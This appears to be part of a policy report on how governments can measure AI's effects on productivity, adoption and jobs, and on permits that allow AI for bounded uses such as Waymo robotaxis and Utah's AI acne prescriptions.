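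A later set of experiments, *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), had people make advertisements with AI agents. People who handed more of the writing to the AI produced better text, but not clearly better images. Teams whose messages stuck to the task did better on every measure, including images, where the AI was weaker on average. But participants chose how much to delegate and how to communicate, so the successful teams may simply have been more careful.

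### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Unlike the consultants, the software developers in METR's trial had to estimate how much AI had helped them, and they were badly wrong. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

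Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers could leave the AI off whenever they expected it not to help. In Gans's model, a calibrated user with that freedom can never do worse on average than someone without AI. The slowdown therefore suggests that these developers, who knew their projects very well, could not tell which tasks to give the AI. A regulator shouldn't treat a firm's own estimate of AI's benefits as a measurement.

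Becker and colleagues studied sixteen experts working on large, mature projects, so their result provides little evidence about beginners. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on people and AI, cites field experiments in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with AI, with the largest gains among junior staff. Becker and colleagues warned that better models might reverse their result.

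METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. Others ran several AI agents at once, so they could not say how long any one task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

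The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a 6% speedup overall and a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers therefore seem to have some ability to predict where AI helps, though they overestimate how much.

METR's newest design measures the benefit of a newer AI model over an older one, with no group working without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Everyone did the same task, so nobody could hold back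 tasks, but one task in one field can't support a general estimate.

Employers and ministries also have trouble running these experiments once staff depend on a tool, because few will agree to work without it and those who do are unlikely to be typical. An agency that wants to know what AI adds to its work has the best chance of finding out before it gives the software to everyone, for example by introducing it first in randomly chosen offices.

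### Simulated patients and screened women

The Swedish mammography trial had such a comparison group, and it followed patients as well as the people treating them. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every scan, as usual. In the other, software estimated the risk of cancer on each scan and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read each low-risk scan and two read each high-risk scan. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

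Microsoft's MAI-DxO system has several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares it with generalist physicians who worked through the same very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Microsoft's study of the system, published in *Science* in October, did not involve treating patients.

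| | Microsoft's simulation | Swedish screening trial |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | AI alone against doctors alone | Radiologists with AI against two radiologists without it |
| Main result | 83% against 36% correct on very hard cases; 80% against 47% on more typical emergency cases | 80.5% against 73.8% of cancers detected at screening |
| Effect on patients | Not measured | 12% fewer cancers between screenings, not statistically significant |
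| Use it could justify | A second opinion for a doctor with a difficult case | One radiologist instead of two for low-risk scans |

The large gap between Microsoft's AI and doctors depends partly on who the doctors were and what they could consult. Park (2026), in the Korean news report *Better Than a Doctor*, writes that doctors were right in 36% of the very hard cases with reference materials and 22% without them. Specialists or teams usually handle such cases, but they took no part in the comparison. Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian report *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors' Diagnoses in Complex Cases*, adds that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and that Microsoft's panel method contributed a further gain.

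Even with the fairest possible comparison group, the simulation could not show a regulator what would happen in a clinic. The very hard cases all had unusual diagnoses, whereas most clinic patients have ordinary ones. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has an unusual disease, and the system finds 83% of these patients but also wrongly suggests such a disease in 2% of everyone else. It would raise about 24 false alarms for each correct diagnosis. The system could do more harm than good through needless tests and treatment, even with an accurate 83% figure. Simulated patients also cannot forget a symptom or miss an appointment. As EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes, the simulation did not establish patient outcomes.

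These results can therefore support letting a doctor who is stuck on a difficult case ask the system for ideas, but not letting the system diagnose any patient who walks in. The stuck doctor has already ruled out the common explanations and still decides on the treatment.

The Swedish trial supports a change in routine for every woman screened, including those whose scans only one person will now read. Women in the AI group had no more false alarms, and interim results showed that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. But finding more cancers at screening does not prove a benefit, because some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm. Cancers that women discover between screenings are a better test, since they include the dangerous ones that screening missed. Women screened with AI had 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 for women screened without it. The 95% confidence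 interval ran from 35% fewer of these cancers with AI to 18% more.

The trial's results make a large increase in missed cancers unlikely, which is what a health service needs to know before it replaces a second reader. They don't establish a reduction, and if the true fall is 12%, a trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming it. Regulators would rarely approve anything if they required proof of improved outcomes at that level, but they could reasonably approve this use if they required only proof that outcomes were not seriously worse. Approval should cover only the software tested, in screening programmes similar to the Swedish one.

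Some studies test AI on real patient records but don't measure patient outcomes. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an April study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Given the records of real emergency patients, an OpenAI model matched or outperformed doctors at diagnosis. Real records are a harder test than tidy case reports, but doctors had already treated these patients, so the AI's answers could not affect their care. Microsoft has arranged a study of patients at the same hospital. Regulators could let a system do more as such evidence arrives, much as Utah's pilot of AI prescribing for acne loosens supervision in stages.

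### When a human check adds accuracy

Many rules address doubts about AI by requiring a person to check its output. Whether the check makes the result more accurate depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Margondai and colleagues summarise an analysis by Vaccaro and co-authors (2024) that pooled 106 experiments. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

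Most of those experiments used simpler software than today's language models, and their results varied enormously, so the averages don't show what would happen in any one workplace. A 2024 trial by Goh and co-authors, also in the review, found the same pattern with GPT-4. Physicians who could use the model had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 92%. If a hospital required physicians to approve the model's answers, and they behaved as they did in the trial, the hospital would lose most of the model's advantage.

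People sometimes rely on AI too little and sometimes too much. Radiologists in a study by Agarwal and co-authors gave too little weight to AI predictions, so the predictions didn't improve their average performance. In a study by Dratsch and co-authors, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong, and experience only partly protected them.

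This doesn't contradict the Swedish trial, because Dratsch and co-authors planted the wrong suggestions, and real software may seldom make such errors. Suppose a radiologist working alone is right on 80% of scans, and one using the software is right on 90% of scans when the software is right and 30% when it is wrong. The software raises the radiologist's accuracy only if it errs on fewer than one scan in six.

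Pooled averages can also mislead about tasks where people are stronger than AI. Most consultants solved the brand case on their own, and GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, yet consultants with the model did worse than those without it. Putting a person in charge offers little protection if they see a convincing AI answer first. The order of work may matter as much as having a person involved, and a rule could require people to record their own judgment before they see the AI's.

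Checking also takes time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to more revisions. Programmers produced code faster, but review had become a bottleneck, and much of the gain never reached the finished software. A rule requiring the same review of every change would make the bottleneck worse, including for changes where reviewers seldom find anything.

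Margondai and colleagues cite a study by Ben Green, who examined 41 government policies requiring human oversight of algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make a flawed system look safe. Margondai and colleagues propose setting standards for the combined performance of person and machine rather than requiring a person to be present. An organisation could plant known errors among the AI's outputs and count how many the reviewers catch. The errors would have to be as plausible as those that misled the consultants, or the test would overstate the reviewers' ability.

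An agency could also compare accuracy with and without the reviewer on a sample of cases, separately for each task. It might then keep human review for summaries of case files and drop it for sorting post. A reviewer who makes routine decisions slightly less accurate on average may still be worth keeping if they prevent a rare disastrous one, or if the law requires someone to answer for the decision. The Swedish programme took a middle course, in which a radiologist looked at every scan and the software determined only which scans got a second look.

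### Short trials and fast models

Most of these experiments are too short to show how checking AI's work affects the people who do it. Consultants without AI spent about 38 minutes on the hard case, and METR's programming tasks averaged two hours. Over several months, people might learn a model's weak spots, or they might lose the skill needed to notice its errors. Margondai and colleagues discuss an observational study of 19 experienced endoscopists. After AI became routine, the share of their colonoscopies without AI that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics point out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of skill did not clearly fall. If the loss of skill is real, though, a rule that relies on people to check AI's work could gradually make them worse at it.

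Newer AI models can appear before a long trial's results are published. The consultants used an April 2023 version of GPT-4, but the study did not formally appear in a journal until March 2026 (Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, 2026). Microsoft got its best results from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra by the time the paper appeared. A screening trial must wait about two years just to count the cancers that appear between screenings.

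A regulator can keep such a trial relevant by approving a fixed version of the software and asking for new evidence when the developer replaces it. Instead of repeating a trial of 106,000 women, the developer could run the new version on the stored scans, whose outcomes are now known, and show that it flags at least as many of the cancers without more false alarms. The developer can't tell from stored scans whether radiologists will trust the new version too much, so the screening programme would still have to randomise some of them.

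## Surveys and usage records of adoption by sector

A trial can show what a tool does for the radiologists who use it, but a health ministry also needs to know how many clinics have it. The best source for American businesses is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses from every industry except farming, splits them into six groups and surveys one group every two weeks, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of businesses reported using AI, up from 17.3% a year earlier. Both figures appear in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that reproduces the bureau's series.

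### Use by sector and firm size

The bureau also breaks its results down by sector and firm size. The rows below come from different survey rounds, so each one also gives the rate for all firms at the time. The spring figures are from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The late 2025 figures are from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, and *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna 2026). The programmer and blogger Willison calculated the rates by firm size as averages of six rounds in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The rate for all firms beside them is the average of Kent Applied's national figures over the same rounds.

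| Group | Used AI in past two weeks | All firms at the time | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information (including software and publishing) | 39.7% | 19.8% | Spring 2026 | Census Bureau |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 33% | 18% | Late 2025 | Allen |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | 19.8% | Spring 2026 | Census Bureau |
| Real estate and leasing | 24% | 18% | Late 2025 | Allen |
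| Health care and social assistance | 25.3% | 25.0% | To 1 November 2026 | Kent Applied |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 18% | Late 2025 | Allen |
| Retail trade | 14% | 19.8% | Spring 2026 | Census Bureau |
| Manufacturing | 12% | 18% | Winter 2025–26 | Garcia Luna |
| Accommodation and food services | 8% | 18% | Late 2025 | Allen |
| 250 or more employees | 40.7% | 23.3% | To 4 October 2026 | Willison |
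| 100–249 employees | 33.5% | 23.3% | To 4 October 2026 | Willison |
| 50–99 employees | 27.9% | 23.3% | To 4 October 2026 | Willison |
| 20–49 employees | 23.8% | 23.3% | To 4 October 2026 | Willison |
| 10–19 employees | 22.1% | 23.3% | To 4 October 2026 | Willison |
| 5–9 employees | 21.1% | 23.3% | To 4 October 2026 | Willison |
| 1–4 employees | 23.3% | 23.3% | To 4 October 2026 | Willison |

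AI use varies more by sector than by firm size. In late 2025 firms in the information sector were more than four times as likely to use AI as hotels and restaurants, while the largest firms are now about twice as likely to use it as firms with five to nine employees. Use is higher still among very large firms in the leading sectors. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which analyses extra questions about AI that the bureau asked in those months.

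Many rules need finer categories than sectors. Kent Applied finds that nursing homes and other residential care providers use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and similar clinics. The same row of the table includes child care but not drug companies, which the official classification counts as manufacturers. Estimates for a single sector also have standard errors of one to three percentage points, according to Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, so health care's 0.3-point lead over the national rate is within the margin of error.

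A firm that reports using AI may be doing very little with it. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. The most common was sales and marketing, at 52% of users, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and IT at 41%. Production and distribution were among the least common. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 64% of users had changed nothing about the business to use AI, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills. Only about one business in ten answered the extra questions, though that still produced about 117,000 responses. If firms interested in AI were more likely to reply, the true rates are lower.

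Firms' plans to use AI have predicted adoption six months ahead fairly well. In November 2025, Goldschlag used firms' answers to project a rise of about four percentage points in six months, to about 21%. The rate in mid-May 2026 was 20.6%. That spring, up to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and 25.0% were using it by November. An agency planning half a year ahead can therefore expect an error of a couple of points, but it has no comparable guide for a ten-year plan. Goldschlag's historical examples vary widely. The share of employed adults using a computer at work took 13 years to rise from a quarter to half, while only 12% of American factories had an industrial robot 60 years after the first one.

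### Why the surveys disagree

A town might have ten employers, of which nine are shops with ten workers each and one is a hospital with 910. If only the hospital uses AI, and a third of its staff use it themselves, a survey could correctly report that 10% of employers use AI, that 91% of workers have an employer that uses it, or that about 30% of workers use it themselves.

Employment in the United States is similarly concentrated in large firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but employ 27% of workers, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ 56%. Allen compares the Census survey with the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individual workers, and the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions executives and weights their answers by firm size. The following figures are for the United States in the last four months of 2025. The 10% comes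 from Goldschlag, the 32% from Bonney and colleagues, and the rest from Allen's note.

| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | 10% |
| Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| Firms using AI in any business function, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Workers who used generative AI at work every day of the past week | 12% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
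| Workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |
| Workers whose firm uses any of seven AI technologies | 78% |

Allen thinks the gaps come mainly from the unit each survey counts and the mix of firms in its sample. That seems right for the gap between 18% and 32%, but it can't explain most of the gap between 18% and 78%. Without weighting, the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives would still show 69%, only nine points lower. When both business surveys weight by employment, they are still 46 points apart.

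Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the questions and in who answers them. The Atlanta Fed's list of technologies includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for processing data, and counting only language models cuts the figure to 54%. Executives may also feel pressure to present AI as an efficiency measure. In the Census survey, by contrast, 10% to 11% of respondents did not know whether their firm used AI, and Allen suspects that other respondents count only substantial use.

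The bureau also asked firms whether their workers used AI for any work task, and firms with 41% of all employment said yes. In the survey of individuals, 41% of workers said they used AI at work. The firm figure should be higher, because not everyone uses AI in a firm where some workers do. Either some employers don't know that their staff use AI, or the survey of individuals overstates use.

Changing the wording of a survey question can more than double the reported rate of AI use. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", which was meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. After it began asking about use in "any of its business functions", reported use rose by 159% in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%, and by 47% in professional services. Most manufacturers that use AI therefore seem to use it in the office, not on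 the production line. The old question would be more useful to a regulator of machine safety, and the new one to a ministry planning courses in office software.

A change in a survey question's wording can also make an apparent trend impossible to check. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart showing that AI use among large firms had fallen from about 14% to 12%. Under the new wording, use in the same group rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The two series can't be joined to check whether the earlier dip was real.

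Since 19 October 2026 the question has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Willison traces the change to an executive order. The national rate fell from 24.6% to 24.2% in the first round with the new wording, then rose to 25.0% in the next. The rate in health care fell from 27.6% to 24.6%, but it had risen by almost three points in the round before, so the fall may be noise.

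Payment records give a much higher adoption rate than the Census survey. Ramp handles other firms' spending and measures the share of them that pay for an AI product. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, puts its September figure at 55.9%. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, but Ramp's index covers only a sample of more than 85,000 firms whose transactions it can see. Payment records leave out free tools and AI features inside other software, so they ought to understate use. Ramp's rate is still more than twice the Census rate for the same month, so its customers are probably not typical firms.

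The order of the sectors also differs. Information and finance lead in both Ramp's data and the Census survey, but health care is behind manufacturing and retail in Ramp's data and well ahead of both in the Census survey. A government that wanted to help the slowest adopters would pick different sectors depending on which source it used.

Benaich also cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use somewhere in their organisation. More than a third of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, so the survey is not a good guide to adoption by small businesses.

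### The same job, with and without AI

A sector's adoption rate does not show which tasks workers use AI for. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) took the ten most important tasks in each worker's occupation from a government database and asked which ones the worker did, and which they did with generative AI. They repeated the survey four times between August 2025 and May 2026, with about 5,000 people in each round.

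Adoption has been described as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but use exceeds 70% in only one occupation in six and in no single task. People who do nearly the same work therefore often differ in whether they use it. A programme that offers training to a whole occupation would spend much of its money on people who already use AI, and would miss non-users in occupations with high average use.

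Some of this difference may come from experience. People who have used generative AI for longer use it for more tasks, and workers who have one task for which AI is popular are more likely to use it for their other tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that learning to use AI takes an initial effort, after which each further use takes little. If they are right, adoption will keep rising for some time even if the models stop improving.

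The survey also compares AI use with exposure scores, which explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than their scores predict, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. Workers with a lot of autonomy use it more than predicted. Exposure scores are therefore a poor substitute for data on actual use, even in the country for which they are best developed.

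Surveys of workers can miss tasks that AI has taken over completely. If a company's AI software now sorts the invoices that a clerk used to sort, the clerk no longer does this work and may no longer be employed there, so the survey would record little or no AI use for that task.

### Usage records from AI companies

AI companies' records of how people use their products are more detailed than survey answers. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index based on samples of conversations with Claude. In the edition covering spring 2026, explanations were the most common product of a conversation (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under half at weekends.

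Usage records show sudden changes well. On 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and two days later they had dropped sharply. A tax authority could not learn this from a quarterly survey, and could use it to decide when to publish corrections of common AI mistakes about deductions.

The records also show how closely people supervise the work. In Anthropic's chat products, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, the median session that produced the same kind of writing had one human instruction. An official drafting a rule on human review would want to know which pattern was more common in the field the rule covers.

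One company's users don't represent the whole economy. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 people and linked their answers to their usage. About 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of American jobs. The sample left out anyone who rarely used Claude and included few drivers, cooks or builders. The respondents who delegated most to Claude were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security, but this is weak evidence about the prospects of a warehouse worker whose employer has just bought the software.

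Weighting the records by occupation would correct some of this if companies knew their users' jobs. They mostly guess from the conversation, so a lawyer who edits a contract counts as an editor. Managers made up 23% of Anthropic's survey respondents, yet only 4% of sessions concerned management tasks, presumably because managers ask Claude to draft, analyse or write code. Bick and colleagues found a similar problem in OpenAI's data, where more than 15% of conversations fell under "Edit written materials or documents", a task listed for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers.

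As a result, the company records don't agree with one another or with the survey. Bick and colleagues compared their figures with records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4 across tasks. This also weakens some research on jobs, because several studies have used conversation records to decide which occupations AI has reached. Such records are better suited to describing basic activities. Writing is the most common activity in both OpenAI's records and earlier rounds of the workers' survey.

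### Exposure in 141 countries

Most of this evidence is American, and many governments have no comparable survey. Researchers have filled part of the gap by combining exposure scores for occupations with employment data for 141 countries. A country's score is higher when more of its workers are in highly exposed occupations.

Estimated exposure is considerably higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones, and 50% higher in Europe and Central Asia than in sub-Saharan Africa. Women are more exposed than men in 91% of the countries, because more of them work in offices and sales. The exceptions are countries where women mostly work in agriculture or household businesses.

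The researchers compared their scores with national adoption figures from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI and found that exposure predicts adoption. This supports using the scores to rank countries where no one has measured use. It is weaker evidence that the mix of jobs causes differences in adoption, since rich countries have both more office work and more people who can afford a subscription and a fast connection. The figures also cover only three American companies, so they miss people who use other firms' models. A score that ranks countries correctly may still be wrong about occupations within them, as it often is in the United States.

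A country can also be exposed to AI through jobs abroad. Tajikistan's own exposure score is below average, but money that workers send home from Russia is worth 37% of its GDP, and Russia's exposure is high. Counting that income raises Tajikistan above the average. The size of the risk depends on which jobs the migrants do, because building workers are much less exposed than Russian office staff. Still, a finance ministry in such a country has reason to follow AI in the labour market where its migrants work as well as in its own.

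### From use to results

The link between AI use and results is easiest to trace in programming, because developers leave records of almost everything they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is a large effect, but the target also gave developers a reason to split one change into two. The share reversed is a useful check on quality, but it only catches faults serious enough for someone to notice and undo.

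Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). The first two figures would be consistent if writing code took a little over a third of the work behind a release and the other steps, the weak links, went no faster. Downloads may have lagged because some of the extra software was not worth much to anyone. A government that measured AI's contribution to the software industry by lines of code would have overstated it several times over.

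Elsewhere, most managers see no effect from AI yet. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if it halved the time they spent on the tasks they used it for, it would have saved each of them about 4% of a 40-hour week, which few firms would notice in their accounts.

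The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. Bonney and colleagues find that firms using AI more broadly report better commercial performance, but successful firms have more money to spend on new software, so the link doesn't show whether the AI use or the better performance came first.

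### Jobs by sector

The Census Bureau asked firms using AI how it had affected their total employment in the past six months. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 2.0% said it had cut jobs, 2.3% said it had added them and 95.7% reported no change. In every sector except information, at least 92% reported no change. The answers had been almost the same two years earlier, although far fewer firms used AI then.

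Firms replace tasks with AI more often than they cut jobs because of it, but still rarely. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that, nationally, 10.1% of firms using AI had it do a task that an employee used to do, and 16.1% had it replace existing software or equipment. Among firms where AI took over employees' tasks, the share reporting "a large number" of them rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. Firms in that group make up roughly one in 800 American firms. Bonney and colleagues found that job cuts were more likely where firms used AI in many functions and invested in reorganising around it. After accounting for these factors, they found no significant link between job cuts and workers' own use of AI for their tasks. A labour ministry could therefore learn more by tracking which firms reorganise around AI than by counting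 chatbot users.

These answers leave out some of the most important losses. The bureau asked only firms that used AI, so it would have missed a translation agency that had lost its clients to chatbots but used no AI itself. The figures also count firms rather than jobs, so a company that cut 5,000 jobs and a company that hired one person cancel out.

The latest national figures are also inconclusive. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, and HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) says that hiring had stalled. A loss of 6,000 jobs in a workforce of more than 150 million is too small to distinguish from zero, and hiring could have stalled because of AI, high interest rates or weak demand.

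*Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) gives a partial breakdown of AI's effect on jobs by sector. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. The bank thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend.

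The construction jobs have the clearest connection to AI, but they come from building the machinery, not using it, and may disappear when the building slows. The layoff count depends on companies' own statements. One firm may blame AI when it actually hired too many people, and another may leave vacancies unfilled without announcing it. The effects on marketing and design are plausible, because most people use AI for writing, but a convincing estimate would compare those occupations with similar ones where few people use it. The adoption rates that Bick and colleagues publish make that comparison possible. A researcher who relied only on exposure scores would count clerical workers as heavy users, and so might blame AI for losses that have other causes.

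### Which measure a policy should follow

Rules against deliberate misuse should be based on capability, because a single user can do the harm even where adoption is low. Capability is also the only one of the four measures that testers can assess before a model goes on sale.

A regulator of services needs more detail about adoption than a sector average provides. Suppose a health inspectorate wants to check how clinics use AI in diagnosis. The 25.3% in the table includes nurseries and any clinic that uses a chatbot to write its newsletter. The inspectorate would do better to ask its licensed providers whether they use AI to diagnose, on which patients, and how often a clinician overrules it. It could add those questions to its existing returns, and would need to keep their wording fixed.

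Exposure scores are useful for plans with a long lead time, such as a new college curriculum, because they cover jobs and countries where few people use AI yet. Planners should correct the scores with adoption data wherever they have it. The two measures differ for clerical work, and a college that cut its clerical courses based on exposure scores alone could be acting years too early.

A finance ministry forecasting tax revenue should track output as late in the production chain as it can measure it. For software, that means sales rather than code. But output data arrive too slowly to warn of sudden job losses. For unemployment insurance, the useful figures are vacancies, hours and new claims by occupation, including at firms that don't use AI. The fund also has to be able to pay claims before economists agree on what caused the losses.

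## Rules that permit AI for one bounded use

Once a health inspectorate knows which clinics use AI to diagnose patients, it has to decide what they may do with it. It can allow the AI for one job under stated conditions, as regulators of self-driving cars have long done. This suits a system that is excellent at one task and bad at a similar one better than full approval or a ban.

Engineers call those conditions the operational design domain. SAE International, which writes technical standards for the car industry, uses the term for the conditions a driving system is designed for, such as the type of road, the area, the time of day and the weather. A company might specify dry roads in one city at up to 45 miles an hour. If it starts to snow, the car has to stop somewhere safe, even if it could probably have kept driving safely. A regulator can therefore accept a car that drives badly in snow,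 provided the car can detect when it is snowing.

### A robotaxi permit without freeways

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen American cities. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles removed freeways from the roads where Waymo may operate in the state. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, the department called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones. Three of them had driven into a closed stretch of Route 101 on 5 November, the date in the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

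Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The order covered only California, but Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country. On 18 November its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

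That article also reports that Waymo found its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers it chose for comparison, but the distance is far too long for a gap of that size to be luck.

The 82% figure is still weak evidence about safety in construction zones. If those zones made up one mile in a thousand, and Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous there as human drivers, the overall figure would fall only from 82% to 81%. When a car drives into a closed lane without hitting anyone, the incursion isn't counted as an injury crash, so the department had good reason to act on the incursions themselves.

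The ban on freeways is much wider than the known weak spot, which is construction zones. The department could have forbidden only those zones, but the cars had failed by driving into them, and crews move them from night to night, whereas freeways are on every map. A permit condition is useful only if the system can detect when it applies or an outsider can check that it is met.

An earlier, narrower remedy had also failed. Restrictions and repairs followed similar incidents on 18 May, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars to keep them out of highway construction zones. Such a recall usually means a software update. By 30 November the company had also issued two safety recalls on one day, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

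Because the ban is broad, some passengers will now take the freeway with a human driver. If the 82% figure held on freeways, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevented. The department has said it will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its corrections work, and it could ask Waymo to include crash figures from freeway miles alone.

Regulators can act quickly under this kind of permission. The department modified an existing permit six days after the Route 101 incident, as Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. This let it stop the freeway driving without shutting down a city service that seems safer than the alternative.

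### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah defines the permitted use of an AI prescribing system by illness, patient and drug. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, together with the agency that licenses the profession, can set aside a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, an arrangement regulators call a sandbox. In October 2026, a pilot began in which AI from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne.

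ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's limits. Patients must be adults without severe acne. They fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the AI chooses from a short list of preapproved creams and other topical treatments. It cannot prescribe oral drugs or devise its own treatments.

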